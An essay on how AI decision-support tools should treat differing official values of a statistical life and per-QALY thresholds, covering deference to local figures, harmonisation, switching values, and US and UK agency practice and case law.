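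**An agency stops counting a benefit.** In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from soot and ozone. The best defense of deferring to local figures is that EPA withdrew its price for these pollutants and did not set it to zero, so a deferential tool has no local figure to use and doesn't have to treat those deaths as worthless. A tool that drafts documents for EPA can leave the dollar column empty, as the agency wants, and state that EPA assigns no dollar value to these deaths. It can't state that cleaner air has no health benefits, because that is false and EPA doesn't claim it. A state regulator who uses the same model doesn't have to follow EPA's practice.

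This reply works for a report, but if the tool ranks options by benefits minus costs, an empty cell counts as zero. The tool should therefore decline to calculate a net benefit for these rules unless someone at the agency supplies a price and takes responsibility for it.

The British government raised NICE's threshold range for trade reasons, as part of its medicines deal with the United States. No new evidence about health supported the change, so expertise is now a much weaker reason to use the local figure. The figure is still legitimate, because ministers are responsible for exports and jobs as well as hospitals and can properly take trade into account, even if many health economists think they weighed it badly.

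Deferring to the local figure requires distinguishing between using it and vouching for it. A directive from someone entitled to decide gives people a reason to act in a certain way, while an expert's judgement gives them a reason to believe something. For example, if a drug costs £32,000 per QALY, a tool for NICE can correctly report that the drug falls within the normal range. It shouldn't add that buying the drug will improve the nation's health, because by the health department's estimate of £15,000 per QALY, spending £32,000 elsewhere in the NHS would produce about two QALYs.

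**Two agencies' figures can apply to the same decision.** Suppose a city wants a federal transport grant to redesign a street, which would cost $26 million and prevent two deaths, one from a crash and one from pollution. At the transport department's $14.2 million per death, the benefit is $28.4 million, which exceeds the cost. At EPA's figure of about $12 million in today's prices, the benefit is $24 million, which does not. Someone who favors using the local figure can reply that the right figure depends on who is making the decision, not on the hazard. The transport department is awarding the grant, so its figure applies to both deaths, including the one from pollution.

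That settles more cases than one might expect, and even explains why a single agency may have to follow two sets of White House guidance. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, which covers regulations. But Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, notes that a similar revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal investments, was still in place when the paper was written. A tool would then have had to check whether it was appraising a rule or a grant.

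If two bodies must each approve a project, though, neither has sole authority over the decision, so the first premise fails. The tool can report to each body using that body's figure, but it can't produce a single recommendation by deferring to both.

**No official figure binds the user.** Suppose a driver asks a chatbot whether to pay $600 for a safety feature that would cut her risk of dying by 1 in 20,000 while she owns the car. Buying it implies a VSL of at least $12 million. The transport department's figure would put the benefit at $710, but the department isn't making this decision and has no right to make it for her. The deferrer replies that the argument for using a public body's own figure also applies to the driver. It's her money and her risk, so the local figure is her own. The chatbot can tell her what the feature does and costs, offer the official average as a comparison, and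 let her choose.

This reply is much weaker if somebody else bears the risk. A landlord who asks whether carbon monoxide alarms are worth the money isn't accountable to the tenants as a government is to voters, so there is no special reason to defer to the landlord's own price for the tenants' lives. Unless the law already settles the question by requiring alarms, an official VSL is a better starting point because it is at least meant to reflect what the people at risk would pay.

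All four cases also test the third premise, since "serve" can mean anything from silent obedience to frank advice. White House guidance supports the franker reading. Robinson highlights a sentence in Circular A-4 that warns analysts they can't do good regulatory analysis by formula and need "competent professional judgment". A good adviser updates EPA's $7.4 million for inflation without waiting for an instruction and warns the agency when the available evidence no longer fits the decision, but shouldn't change the figure without telling anybody.

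### What the law requires

An official figure often has less legal force than people assume. American agencies compare the costs and benefits of major rules because presidents have ordered them to. As Arnold & Porter recount, Ronald Reagan's 1981 order barred agencies from regulating unless the potential benefits outweighed the potential costs. Bill Clinton's 1993 order kept the White House review but told agencies to consider important benefits that are hard to measure. If an agency skips the analysis, the president can delay the rule, but courts won't treat the omission in itself as a legal defect.

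Agencies use this freedom. According to Robinson, they often ignore requirements in the guidance, and the analyses of some major rules contain no numbers for benefits. An AI system that followed the guidance exactly would be stricter than many of the officials it worked for.

Costs can matter in court when a statute makes them relevant. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that told EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary". EPA had decided to regulate without considering cost. In a separate analysis for the White House, it estimated annual costs of nearly $10 billion and annual benefits of only $4 million to $6 million from cutting the toxic pollutants themselves, though cutting soot at the same time added $37 billion to $90 billion. The court ruled that EPA had to consider cost, but declined to require a formal analysis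 with a monetary value for every advantage and disadvantage. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that EPA had no general duty to balance quantifiable costs and benefits when setting rules for renewable fuel.

Most of the Clean Air Act works without a price on life. EPA can compare the costs of different pollution controls, but for most programmes Congress didn't ask it to weigh those costs against the monetary value of better health. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets national air quality standards, because the act requires limits "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Trucking companies and other challengers had argued that very strict limits could themselves damage health by closing whole industries and impoverishing the people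 who depended on them. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, accepted that this was "unquestionably true" but found that Congress had known about the problem and dealt with it elsewhere, for example by letting EPA waive some deadlines when essential plants couldn't get the necessary equipment.

Suppose a tool helps EPA staff choose between two limits for ozone. The tighter limit would cost industry an extra $3 billion a year and prevent 150 more deaths, or $20 million per death. With a VSL of about $12 million, the tool would favour the looser limit because of cost, which the Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider when setting the limit. The tool should therefore not use a VSL for this decision. It may still need one for the separate White House analysis of the same rule, and other parts of the act allow governments to consider costs when they decide how to meet the limit. So a system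 that looks up a figure by agency alone, without checking which decision the agency is making, will sometimes give unlawful advice.

### What AI developers tell their models

Developers of language models publish rules for how their models should behave, and these mostly support deference. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among the five values behind the new version. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A transport department that builds a tool on an OpenAI model is the developer, so it can tell the model to use $14.2 million.

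OpenAI doesn't want the model to replace the local figure with one it considers better for the world. In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new version's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". The model should instead raise information or consequences that the person may have overlooked, and the same applies to instructions from developers. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, and a disputed price on life would be one of those.

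Anthropic's rules differ in style but have much the same effect. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Claude should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, from the operators who build products on Claude, and from users. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer. On contested political and moral questions, it should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion.

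Claude can use a figure it doubts and still meet the constitution's very high standard of honesty. Under that standard, an answer counts as honest if the context makes clear which framework the answer assumes. For example, Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. By the same reasoning, it can report that a junction passes at the transport department's VSL without asserting that the VSL is correct.

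Honesty limits what an operator can ask for. A health insurer could instruct a model to rank treatments using a limit of $100,000 per QALY, but it couldn't properly instruct the model to tell patients that treatments above the limit don't work. The case is less clear if the insurer only tells the model not to mention the limit. The model would say nothing false, but a patient who reads "not recommended" will probably take it as a medical judgement.

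Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish for them. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. A department therefore can't assume that a model will use the department's figure whenever it is told to.

Legal scholars including Cullen O'Keefe have proposed a further constraint called law-following AI. They want developers to design AI agents, particularly those used by governments, to refuse to break the law even when the person in charge orders it. Such a system would refuse to choose between ozone limits by cost per death, even if a senior EPA official insisted. An ordinary deferential system might comply because the instruction comes from the agency it serves.

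The proposal would help less with choosing between VSLs, because the law seldom prescribes an amount. It could also make a model too confident about unsettled law. Opponents of EPA's repeal of tighter mercury limits argue that the agency acted unlawfully by not pricing the health benefits. If a model working for EPA refused to help on those grounds, it would be deciding a question for the courts. A sensible version of the proposal would have the model refuse when the law is clear, as it is after *Whitman*, and flag the dispute when it isn't.

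### When deference holds and when it lapses

An adviser has good reason to use the local figure if these conditions hold:

- The body it serves is entitled to make the decision and answers, at least indirectly, to the people whose money and safety are at stake.
- The figure is in force on the date of the decision and covers this kind of decision.
- The law allows a price on life to influence the choice.
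- The adviser presents the figure as the body's own, and doesn't have to say anything false in order to use it.

How easily an official figure can be set aside depends on why it is used. If the only reason is that experts chose it, better evidence is enough to replace it. A hospital with no official VSL of its own might borrow HHS's $14.1 million for this reason, and could drop it after reading a more convincing study. If the reason is legitimacy, better evidence should go to the body that set the figure, which can then change it or keep it. If the reason is predictability, even a justified change should come with notice, so that people who planned around the old figure can adjust.

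When the software no longer has reason to defer to the local figure, it still shouldn't make the decision itself. If it ranked the options on its own, it would use an implicit price that nobody chose. It should ask who is making the decision and which price they want to use, and withhold its ranking if their answer would change the order.

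## The case for harmonising the figures

When two agencies use different official figures, they can prevent fewer deaths than the same money could have prevented. Suppose one uses a VSL of $14 million and the other $7 million. The first approves guard rails that cost $13 million for each death prevented, while the second rejects water filters that cost $8 million. If the guard rails prevent eight deaths, they cost $104 million, which would have bought enough filters to prevent 13. With a shared figure of $10 million, the agencies would approve the filters and reject the guard rails.

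The argument for harmonising the figures generalises this example:

1. Preventing a death is worth the same whichever public body does it.
2. Bodies with different figures will pay more to prevent some deaths than others would have cost to prevent.
3. One figure would therefore save more lives for the same money, and give people who face the same risk the same protection.
4. An AI system that serves many bodies could apply that figure everywhere.

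When industry pays for safety rules, the reallocation argument doesn't require anyone to move money between budgets. Each agency only has to change which rules it approves.

Harmonising the main American agencies' figures would bring a modest gain at most, because the figures already fall between about $12 million and $14.2 million. Differences by age, and between VSLs and values per life year, are much larger.

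In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi argues for a single VSL on grounds of fairness. Workers at the tenth percentile of income have a personal VSL of about half the average, so using the average gives their safety 1.9 times the weight that their own willingness to pay would.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three. A government that sets one figure for its agencies is using its own authority, while a software company that does so is using the agencies' authority. The two kinds of harmonising therefore need separate arguments. The clearest recent example of harmonising by a government concerns children.

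### Twice the price for a child

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates toys, cribs and thousands of other kinds of products. In 2018 it was still using EPA's VSL for people of every age when it published a review it had commissioned from Raich, Baxter and colleagues (2018), *Valuing Reductions in Fatal Risks to Children*. The reviewers preferred studies that used the same method to value risks to children and adults, because a gap between child and adult values from separate studies might only reflect different questions or samples. Sixteen publications passed their basic screening. One met all seven quality criteria and four met many of them. These five put a child's VSL at 1.2 to 3.0 times an adult's, with a midpoint of roughly 2.

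The Commission adopted that midpoint in April 2024. CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) sets the value at $13.0 million for adults, a figure taken from HHS, and $26.0 million for anyone under 18. Children earn no wages and can't say what they would pay for safety, so the Commission relied on what parents would pay. It also noted that Congress had told it to prioritise protecting children. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) had asked for a child figure at least twice the adult one. In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*, Commissioner Richard Trumka Jr. expected the change to lead to more protective rules across the rest of government as well.

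Kniesner and Viscusi criticised the proposal in a 2023 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They pointed out that the evidence came from five articles based on four surveys, that half the samples were foreign, and that the surveys dealt with illness rather than accidents such as strangulation by a blind cord. The Commission had a good answer on the foreign samples, since leaving them out would have raised the midpoint to 2.25.

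In their longer review, *A Tale of the Tails*, Kniesner and Viscusi (2024) complicate their own point about accidents by reporting that one of the research teams did ask about road crashes. Parents' answers implied a VSL for children 40% higher than for adults in Italy and 60% higher in the Czech Republic, while for cancer there was no difference. That supports a premium for accidents, but a smaller one than the Commission chose.

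The French survey is a bigger problem for the doubling. In one analysis, parents valued a risk to their child at 2.6 times the same risk to themselves, and a risk to another adult in the household at 2.5 times. They may have been expressing concern for their family in general rather than for children specifically.

Parents' purchases also give mixed evidence. The use of child car seats implies a VSL of $6.4 million to $11.5 million, well inside the range of $3.8 million to $17.2 million implied by adults' use of seat belts. But Byl (2013) used the market for infant car seats to argue for a child figure one and a half to two times the adult one. Overall, the evidence makes some premium for children likely, but it can't show that the right multiple is two.

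Under the guidance, the value of preventing a person's death also fell by half when they turned 18. Kniesner and Viscusi describe a drop of 75%, but they compare the doubled figure with their own estimate of $6.1 million from the wages of 18-year-olds, a figure no agency uses. A gradual decline would be more plausible. In one American survey about asthma, parents' answers implied nearly $20 million for a four-year-old and less than $9 million for a 15-year-old. The Commission replied that it often has only a handful of recorded deaths, too few to forecast how many children of each age a rule would save.

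### The withdrawal

On 24 February 2026 the Commission, now with a Trump-appointed acting chairman, withdrew the guidance and went back to one VSL for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it gave four main reasons: other agencies don't use a separate figure for children, the evidence is thin, the cut-off at 18 is arbitrary, and courts might strike down rules that relied on the doubling. It also objected that the doubling made it look as if the Commission was inflating benefits to justify rules it already wanted.

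Two of these reasons are weaker than they look. The notice faults the 2024 guidance for not defining a child, but the guidance plainly applies to anyone under 18. As evidence of the legal risk, the notice cites a 2023 case in which a federal appeals court threw out the Commission's rule on blind cords, but the passage it quotes is about arithmetic mistakes. Kniesner and Viscusi write that the analysis of that rule used the doubled figure. CPSC says it used higher values for children only to test how much the result would change. Either way, doubling the VSL wouldn't have been enough, because the cords kill about nine people a year and the benefits would have come close to the costs only if the VSL were tripled.

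The Commission argued for consistency on legal and practical grounds. In 2024 it had described itself as an independent agency to which White House guidance did not apply. In 2026 it held that the Constitution gives the president all executive power, and that it had previously paid too little attention to the benefits of "consistent application of principles across the whole of government". In its press release (CPSC, 2026), the Commission added that consistent methods give companies clear and predictable rules, and described the withdrawal as part of an effort to reduce regulatory burdens.

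### Harmonising downwards

Consistency is a reason for every agency to use the same figure for a child, but not for that figure to be $13 million. If the other agencies had followed the Commission and doubled theirs, as Trumka hoped, the figures would have been just as consistent.

The choice of level can decide whether a rule passes. A crib standard that costs $19 million for each infant death it prevents would pass at $26 million and fail at $13 million. The standard is worth having if a child's VSL is at least 1.46 times an adult's. *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and colleagues, 2019), an update of the 2018 review, found ratios from 0.6 to 2.9, most of them above 1.5. Robinson nevertheless advised the Commission that the research was too uncertain to use a doubling as its main estimate, and asked why it hadn't reserved the adjustment for sensitivity tests.

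The Commission could reasonably find the evidence too weak to value children's lives at twice the adult figure. But that weakness isn't evidence that the values are equal, as a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL) assumes. The 2003 White House circular advises that values for children should be at least as high as those for adults, so the Commission has moved from the middle of the estimated range to the lowest level the circular recommends.

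The same reasoning could justify even lower figures. If matching other agencies were enough, agencies could match EPA by no longer pricing deaths from soot. Anyone who harmonises official figures therefore needs a separate argument about the right level, preferably made before anyone knows which rules will pass.

The press release's claim that no other agency used the Commission's approach is true of the flat doubling, but EPA had reached almost the same figure for newborns by a different method. Its 2023 estimate of the damage from greenhouse gases scaled the VSL by remaining life expectancy. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that this implies $24.8 million at birth, $12.6 million at 40 and $2.8 million at 80, in 2022 dollars. The Commission's figure for children was $24.6 million in the same dollars. At the same time, EPA used one VSL for all ages in its ordinary rules, so even a single agency's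 figures can need harmonising.

### Linking lives, life years and QALYs

British departments value deaths prevented on the roads, years of life gained from cleaner air, and QALYs gained from health policies. They take these values from separate lines of research, so different departments can assign different values to the same improvement in survival. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026) propose a way to link the three values without making every department use the same unit.

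Their common measure is the gain in life expectancy. Lowering someone's risk of dying this year also raises their chance of being alive in every later year. For anyone below about 80, a good approximation is:

gain in life expectancy ≈ reduction in risk × remaining life expectancy

Cutting the risk of dying by 4 in 10,000 for one year adds about 7.5 days to the life expectancy of a British 30-year-old, but only 2.3 days to that of a 70-year-old. Extra survival during that year accounts for 0.15 days in both cases. The rest comes from later years, and the younger person has more of them.

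The proposed survey starts with an illness that lasts a year and doesn't kill. Here is how it could work for one person with 40 years left to live, using invented answers:

1. Ask what she would pay for a quick and complete cure. She says £2,000.
2. Describe a treatment that will either cure her or kill her, and ask for the highest risk of death she would accept. She says 1 in 1,000. A cut of 1 in 1,000 in her risk of dying is then worth the same to her as the cure, so her VSL is £2,000 ÷ 0.001, or £2 million.
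3. Multiply the 1 in 1,000 by her 40 years. The cure is worth as much to her as 0.04 of a year of life, so her VSLY is £2,000 ÷ 0.04, or £50,000.
4. Ask what gain in full health would be equally good. If her answers imply 0.032 of a QALY, her value per QALY is £2,000 ÷ 0.032, or £62,500.

All three values come from the same £2,000, so they can't contradict each other. The transport department can go on using a VSL and the health department a value per QALY. The calculation assumes that people value each year of life equally, and it depends on people giving sensible answers to a hard question about small risks of death. Nielsen and colleagues have so far set out the method, not a set of national figures. The method also can't be used to estimate what it costs the NHS to produce a QALY.

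A further problem arises when departments turn many people's answers into national averages. Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*, shows that at most one of the three values can be the same at every age. If the VSL is constant, the value per life year must rise as people get older, because the same total covers fewer years. The table values the risk reduction of 4 in 10,000 in two ways, treating the invented £2 million and £50,000 as national averages:

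| | Aged 30 | Aged 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same VSL for everybody (£2 million) | £800 | £800 |
| Same value per life year for everybody (£50,000) | £1,022 | £308 |

Hammitt finds that, with realistic inputs, this choice can change the value of a temporary risk reduction for a newborn or an 80-year-old by a factor of up to three. For a reduction that lasts for life, the factor can exceed ten. A government could avoid the contradiction by letting two of the three values vary with age, but it would first have to decide whether to value all lives equally or all years of life equally.

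### Four ways to combine figures

| What the bodies share | What can still differ | A measure costing $13 million per death prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One central value, such as $14.1 million | Nothing | Passes everywhere |
| A weighted average of studies | Nothing, once they agree on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| A range, such as HHS's $6.6 million to $21.5 million | Each body's choice within the range | Undecided |
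| A method, with local inputs | Income, age and price year | Passes in some places and fails in others |

One central value is the simplest to apply and check, but it hides how uncertain the research is unless the authority publishes a range beside it.

A **weighted average** makes better use of the evidence, but only if it combines studies and not official figures. Averaging the American agencies' VSLs would count some of the same evidence more than once, because all of them rely heavily on wage studies. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* describes a random-effects model, which assumes that the true value differs from study to study. In such a model each study's weight is:

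weight = 1 ÷ (the study's own variance + the variance between studies)

Suppose one study finds $6 million with a standard error of $1 million, and another finds $12 million with a standard error of $3 million. If both measure the same true value, the weighted average is $6.6 million, because the more precise study gets much more weight. If true values vary between studies with a standard deviation of $3 million, the weights are closer together and the average rises to $8.1 million. The OECD's findings draw on 277 studies, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Mortality Valuation In Policy Assessment*, but even with that many studies, analysts still have to judge whether the true values vary.

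A common range suits places with little research of their own. *Conducting Benefit-Cost Analysis in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* describes a proposal by Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe for a standard set of sensitivity tests. Analysts would start from several VSLs estimated in rich countries and adjust them for income under several assumptions. Studies by different teams would then be comparable even where nobody knows the right figure.

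A **common method** usually adjusts a shared starting value for local income:

local VSL = base VSL × (local income ÷ base income)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, which measures how strongly the VSL responds to income. If the base VSL is $14.2 million, a place with half the base income gets a VSL of $7.1 million when e is 1 and about $10 million when e is 0.5. Viscusi cites American estimates of e from 0.25 to 1.4, so bodies that agree on the formula but not on e would still arrive at very different figures.

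Within one country, a single central value with a published range is probably the best option for safety rules, as long as the figures measure the same thing. Agencies should also use the same formula to update it. The Commission's 2024 guidance did this well, using HHS's formula to update the value from $9.0 million in 2013 to $13.0 million in 2023.

### Differences with reasons, and errors without borders

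One objection to harmonising is that some figures differ for good reasons. A single British price per QALY would erase the distinction between what people would pay for health and what the NHS gives up to produce it. Supporters of harmonising can accept this and limit their argument to figures that serve the same purpose and cover the same people and risks. That would exclude most of the large differences between official figures, along with most of the gains expected from harmonising.

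Age is harder to exclude, because the VSL measured from wages rises and then falls with age. Kniesner and Viscusi believe this difference is real, but they still favour one VSL for everybody on grounds of equity.

The second objection is that an error in a shared figure affects every user. Viscusi warns that wage studies based on older data about deaths at work may overstate the VSL by 70% to 80%. If a shared figure of $14 million were 75% too high, the true value would be $8 million, and every agency would wrongly approve measures costing between $8 million and $14 million per life saved.

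Agencies can make fewer mistakes with a shared figure than with separate ones. Suppose ten agencies have figures that are each typically wrong by $4 million, in unrelated directions. The average of the ten is typically wrong by only about $1.3 million because the errors largely cancel, but each agency uses its own figure to make decisions. An agency whose figure is too low rejects good measures, and one whose figure is too high approves bad ones. If pooling their research gave them a shared figure with a typical error of $2 million, each agency would make better decisions, even though all ten would now be wrong in the same direction.

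Research on shared algorithms gives a reason for caution about harmonising the figures. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms that hire from the same pool of applicants, and showed that the firms can make worse hires overall if they all switch to one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. The result doesn't apply directly to agencies, because they don't compete for applicants, but as with the firms, testing a figure in one agency won't show what happens when all of them use it.

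The care-management software that used medical bills to measure illness is a closer parallel. Many health systems bought it, so one design choice could disadvantage Black patients in all of them. Supporters of harmonising can reply that a shared product also has to be fixed only once, which is fair if somebody is looking for errors. Separate figures at least give people a reason to ask why they differ. A government that adopts one figure removes that reason, so it should pay for independent reviews instead.

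The American agencies would lose less of this protection than it seems, because their figures were never very independent. HHS and the transport department both rely on the wage studies, so if those studies are badly wrong, both agencies' figures are already wrong.

### Nobody asked the software

The last objection applies only when the software does the harmonising. Suppose a company sells one appraisal tool to 30 state agencies, whose VSLs range from $9 million to $14 million. The company replaces them all with $12 million to make the tool's recommendations consistent. In a state that uses $14 million, a measure that costs $13 million per death prevented now fails, although no official in that state decided that it should.

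The Commission's case shows that a public authority can make clear who chose each figure and why, which such a company can't. The Commission published a draft in March 2023, took comments for 60 days and answered them in print. When it reversed itself 22 months after adopting the guidance, it had to give reasons that anyone could check against the earlier document. This process doesn't guarantee stability or a correct figure, since it produced two opposite policies in under two years.

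Supporters of harmonising can fairly reply that leaving the figures alone is also a choice, and that more people die as a result. But the agencies made that choice and can revisit it. A company that thinks they are wrong can show them how many more deaths they would prevent with a common figure. It could also take the evidence to the White House budget office, which coordinates the agencies. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, thinks a consistent framework will probably need more guidance from that office over time, though the paper's examples are discounting and the treatment of rich and poor rather than the VSL.

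The case for harmonising is stronger where no local figure exists. If nobody gives a price for human life to a chatbot that advises landlords in several countries on carbon monoxide alarms, its advice will rest on an implicit price that may change with the wording of the question. A fixed, published default would treat those landlords' tenants more alike, and it would overrule nobody as long as users could replace it.

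Software can also harmonise the parts of the calculation that involve no choice about what a life is worth. It can convert every figure to the same price year, keep deaths separate from QALYs, and detect when two offices of one agency have entered different values by mistake. If the White House set a single VSL, a system that already recorded which figure each agency used could switch every agency to it in a day. A mistaken figure would spread just as fast, so the system should keep the old figures and list every recommendation that the new one reverses.

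## The case for showing the conflict

A tool can use the local figure and still tell its user when another official figure would reverse the recommendation. The argument for doing this is:

1. The user has to answer for the decision.
2. Sometimes the recommendation depends on which official figure the tool uses.
3. People who answer for a decision should know what it depends on.
4. So the tool should tell the user when the choice of figure decides the result.

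Suppose a county engineer asks whether to spend $50 million on rebuilding a junction, and the tool gives only a recommendation to go ahead. If a resident later asks why the county spent so much, the engineer can't answer honestly without knowing that the scheme passed at one official value of a life and would have failed at another.

This argument doesn't require the tool to list every figure or to stop making recommendations. If every relevant figure gives the same result, the second premise is false for that decision and the user has nothing to learn from the disagreement.

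Government guidance already asks human analysts for something similar. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells them to calculate switching values for at least the preferred option and to present them with the results. It leaves decision makers to balance costs, risks and fairness, and tells analysts not to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a set threshold. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) divides the work similarly for benefits that nobody can price. It treats the weight they deserve as a value judgement for the president and the president's appointees, but says analysts can help by calculating how large the benefits would have to be for a rule to break even.

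### Finding the switching value

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows the method on an imaginary project called Willow. In present values, Willow brings benefits of £3,540,000, costs £2,000,000 to set up and costs another £958,000 to run. The analyst sets benefits minus all costs to zero and solves for the set-up cost, which comes to £2,582,000. The set-up could therefore run 29% over budget before Willow stopped being worthwhile.

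The same steps work when the unknown is the price on a life:

net value = (price per death × deaths prevented) + other benefits − costs

switching value = (costs − other benefits) ÷ deaths prevented

An alternative is to test a few values. The Treasury does this too, raising Willow's equipment costs by 20% and then 40%, which cuts its net value from £582,000 to £507,000 and £432,000. Willow passes both tests, but they don't show how much further its costs could rise before it failed. A switching value shows that limit, and it doesn't depend on which official figures the tool's designer found. If an agency later publishes a new figure, anyone can compare it with the existing switching value without rerunning the appraisal.

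A decision-support system could use this procedure:

1. Identify the decision, who governs it, and whether the law allows a price on life to affect it.
2. Collect the official figures that might apply, with their sources and dates.
3. Convert them to one unit, currency and price year.
4. Calculate the switching value.
5. Raise the conflict only if the switching value lies between two figures with a real claim on the decision, meaning that they share a purpose and cover the same people and risks.
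6. Name the local figure and its source, and give the result under it first.
7. Record the figures, the switching value and what the user decided.

Step 4 is harder when the deaths lie in the future. The Green Book discounts most costs and benefits at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, but discounts effects on life and health at 1.5%. The higher rate partly reflects the expectation that people will be richer later and value an extra pound less, but being richer won't make them value an extra year of life less. A British scheme that costs £17.5 million today and prevents one death a year for the next ten years has a switching value of about £1.9 million at 1.5% and about £2.1 million at 3.5%. Britain's figure for preventing a death is roughly £2 million, so a tool that discounted the deaths at 3.5% could wrongly report that the scheme fails.

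When users have more than two options, as they often do, the tool should compare each option with the next cheaper one. Suppose a basic redesign of a street costs $16 million and prevents four deaths, while a full one costs $46 million and prevents six. The full redesign prevents two more deaths for an extra $30 million, or $15 million each, which is more than the US transport department's figure of $14.2 million. At that figure the basic redesign is the better choice, even though the full one averages less than $8 million per death prevented.

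The record in step 7 is useful because official figures can rise substantially in a few years. The Department of Transportation (2008) set its VSL at $5.8 million, so a scheme costing $7.5 million per death prevented would have failed. Five years later, the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) gave a VSL of $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. After inflation, the same scheme would have cost about $8 million per death prevented, so it would have passed. An agency that had recorded its switching values could find every such scheme with one search.

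### Two road schemes

The junction costs $50 million and is expected to prevent five deaths. If it has no other benefits, its switching value is $10 million. A second scheme would put guard rails on a mountain road for $12 million and is expected to prevent four deaths, so its switching value is $3 million. The US Department of Transportation would fund both, so its $14.2 million is the local figure. That figure and the HHS figures Kearsley gives for 2026 are all in 2025 dollars, so they need no conversion.

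In its 2013 guidance, the transport department also told analysts to test their results at $5.2 million and $12.9 million. If those values had risen at the same rate as the main figure, they would now be about $8.1 million and $20.1 million.

| Figure for each death prevented | Junction ($10 million per death) | Guard rails ($3 million per death) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HHS, low estimate: $6.6 million | Fails | Passes |
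| Transport, low test value: about $8.1 million | Fails | Passes |
| EPA: about $12 million | Passes | Passes |
| HHS, central estimate: $14.1 million | Passes | Passes |
| Transport, main figure: $14.2 million | Passes | Passes |

For the junction, the tool should write something like this:

"This scheme costs $10 million per expected death prevented. It passes at $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure for this decision, but would fail at $6.6 million, the low end of the health department's range."

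For the guard rails, it can be more reassuring:

"This scheme costs $3 million per expected death prevented. It passes at the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million and at every other federal figure in this tool."

The first notice needs the words "low end" because all three agencies' main figures favour rebuilding the junction. Without those words, the notice would falsely imply that the health department disagrees with the transport department. The low estimate is useful as a warning about the research behind both departments' figures. The warning is justified because Banzhaf's combined estimate from several reviews is about $10 million in today's prices, and on that evidence rebuilding the junction would come close to breaking even.

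The notice shows the engineer how heavily the result depends on the transport department's $14.2 million figure, without suggesting a replacement. A transport official might object that the health department has no say over roads, and that the tool is reopening a question the transport department has settled. But in its 2013 guidance, the transport department itself wanted analysts to test a low value, and the junction fails at that value too. When the department introduced such tests in 2008, it said they would help decision-makers recognise how imprecise any VSL is and how far a result depends on it.

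The forecast of deaths prevented, however, may be less reliable than the price on a life. If the junction prevents three deaths instead of five, it costs $16.7 million per death and fails at the local figure. The tool can also calculate a switching value for the number of deaths prevented. At $14.2 million per death, the scheme must prevent at least 3.5 deaths to be worth its cost. An engineer who distrusts the traffic model would learn more from that number than from any disagreement between agencies, so the tool should show it beside the notice.

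Another reason to show the number of deaths is that, as Milford argues, a dollar value can obscure the risks behind it. Someone who rejects every official price can still consider whether to spend $50 million to prevent five deaths.

### Who should see it, and how often

The notice should appear on the engineer's screen before the engineer recommends the junction, and in the approval document, where the official who signs off the funding will see it. The official needs it more, because the engineer probably has no power to change the department's VSL. Auditors and the department's economists need the record, which would show them how often the choice of figure decides a result.

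People would learn to ignore the notices if there were too many. Suppose the costs of the schemes a tool assesses are spread evenly between zero and $30 million per death prevented. If the tool flagged a conflict whenever the switching value fell inside the HHS range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, it would flag about half of all schemes. If it used only the agencies' main figures, from about $12 million to $14.2 million, it would flag about 7%.

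A reasonable compromise is to print the sentence in the results in both situations but interrupt the user only in the second, when an agency's main figure would reverse the answer. In the junction example, the tool would print the sentence without interrupting the user. The tool should also interrupt when two bodies that must both approve a scheme use figures on opposite sides of the switching value.

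### Whether people use what they see

Showing the conflict does little good if users skip or misunderstand it. Robinson, who has worked on policy analysis for more than 40 years, says regulatory analyses are difficult to follow even for people with substantial experience writing them. She recommends templates, training in clear writing and time to review the text before publication. Given a range such as "$6.6 million to $21.5 million", some readers will wrongly assume that every value in it is equally likely, and others that they may use whichever they like.

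The notice about the junction avoids some of this, because it gives one cost and two prices to compare it with. But there seems to be no experiment on how planners or doctors respond to this kind of notice about the price on a life. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which studied whether talking to an AI model changes what people care about while they make a decision.

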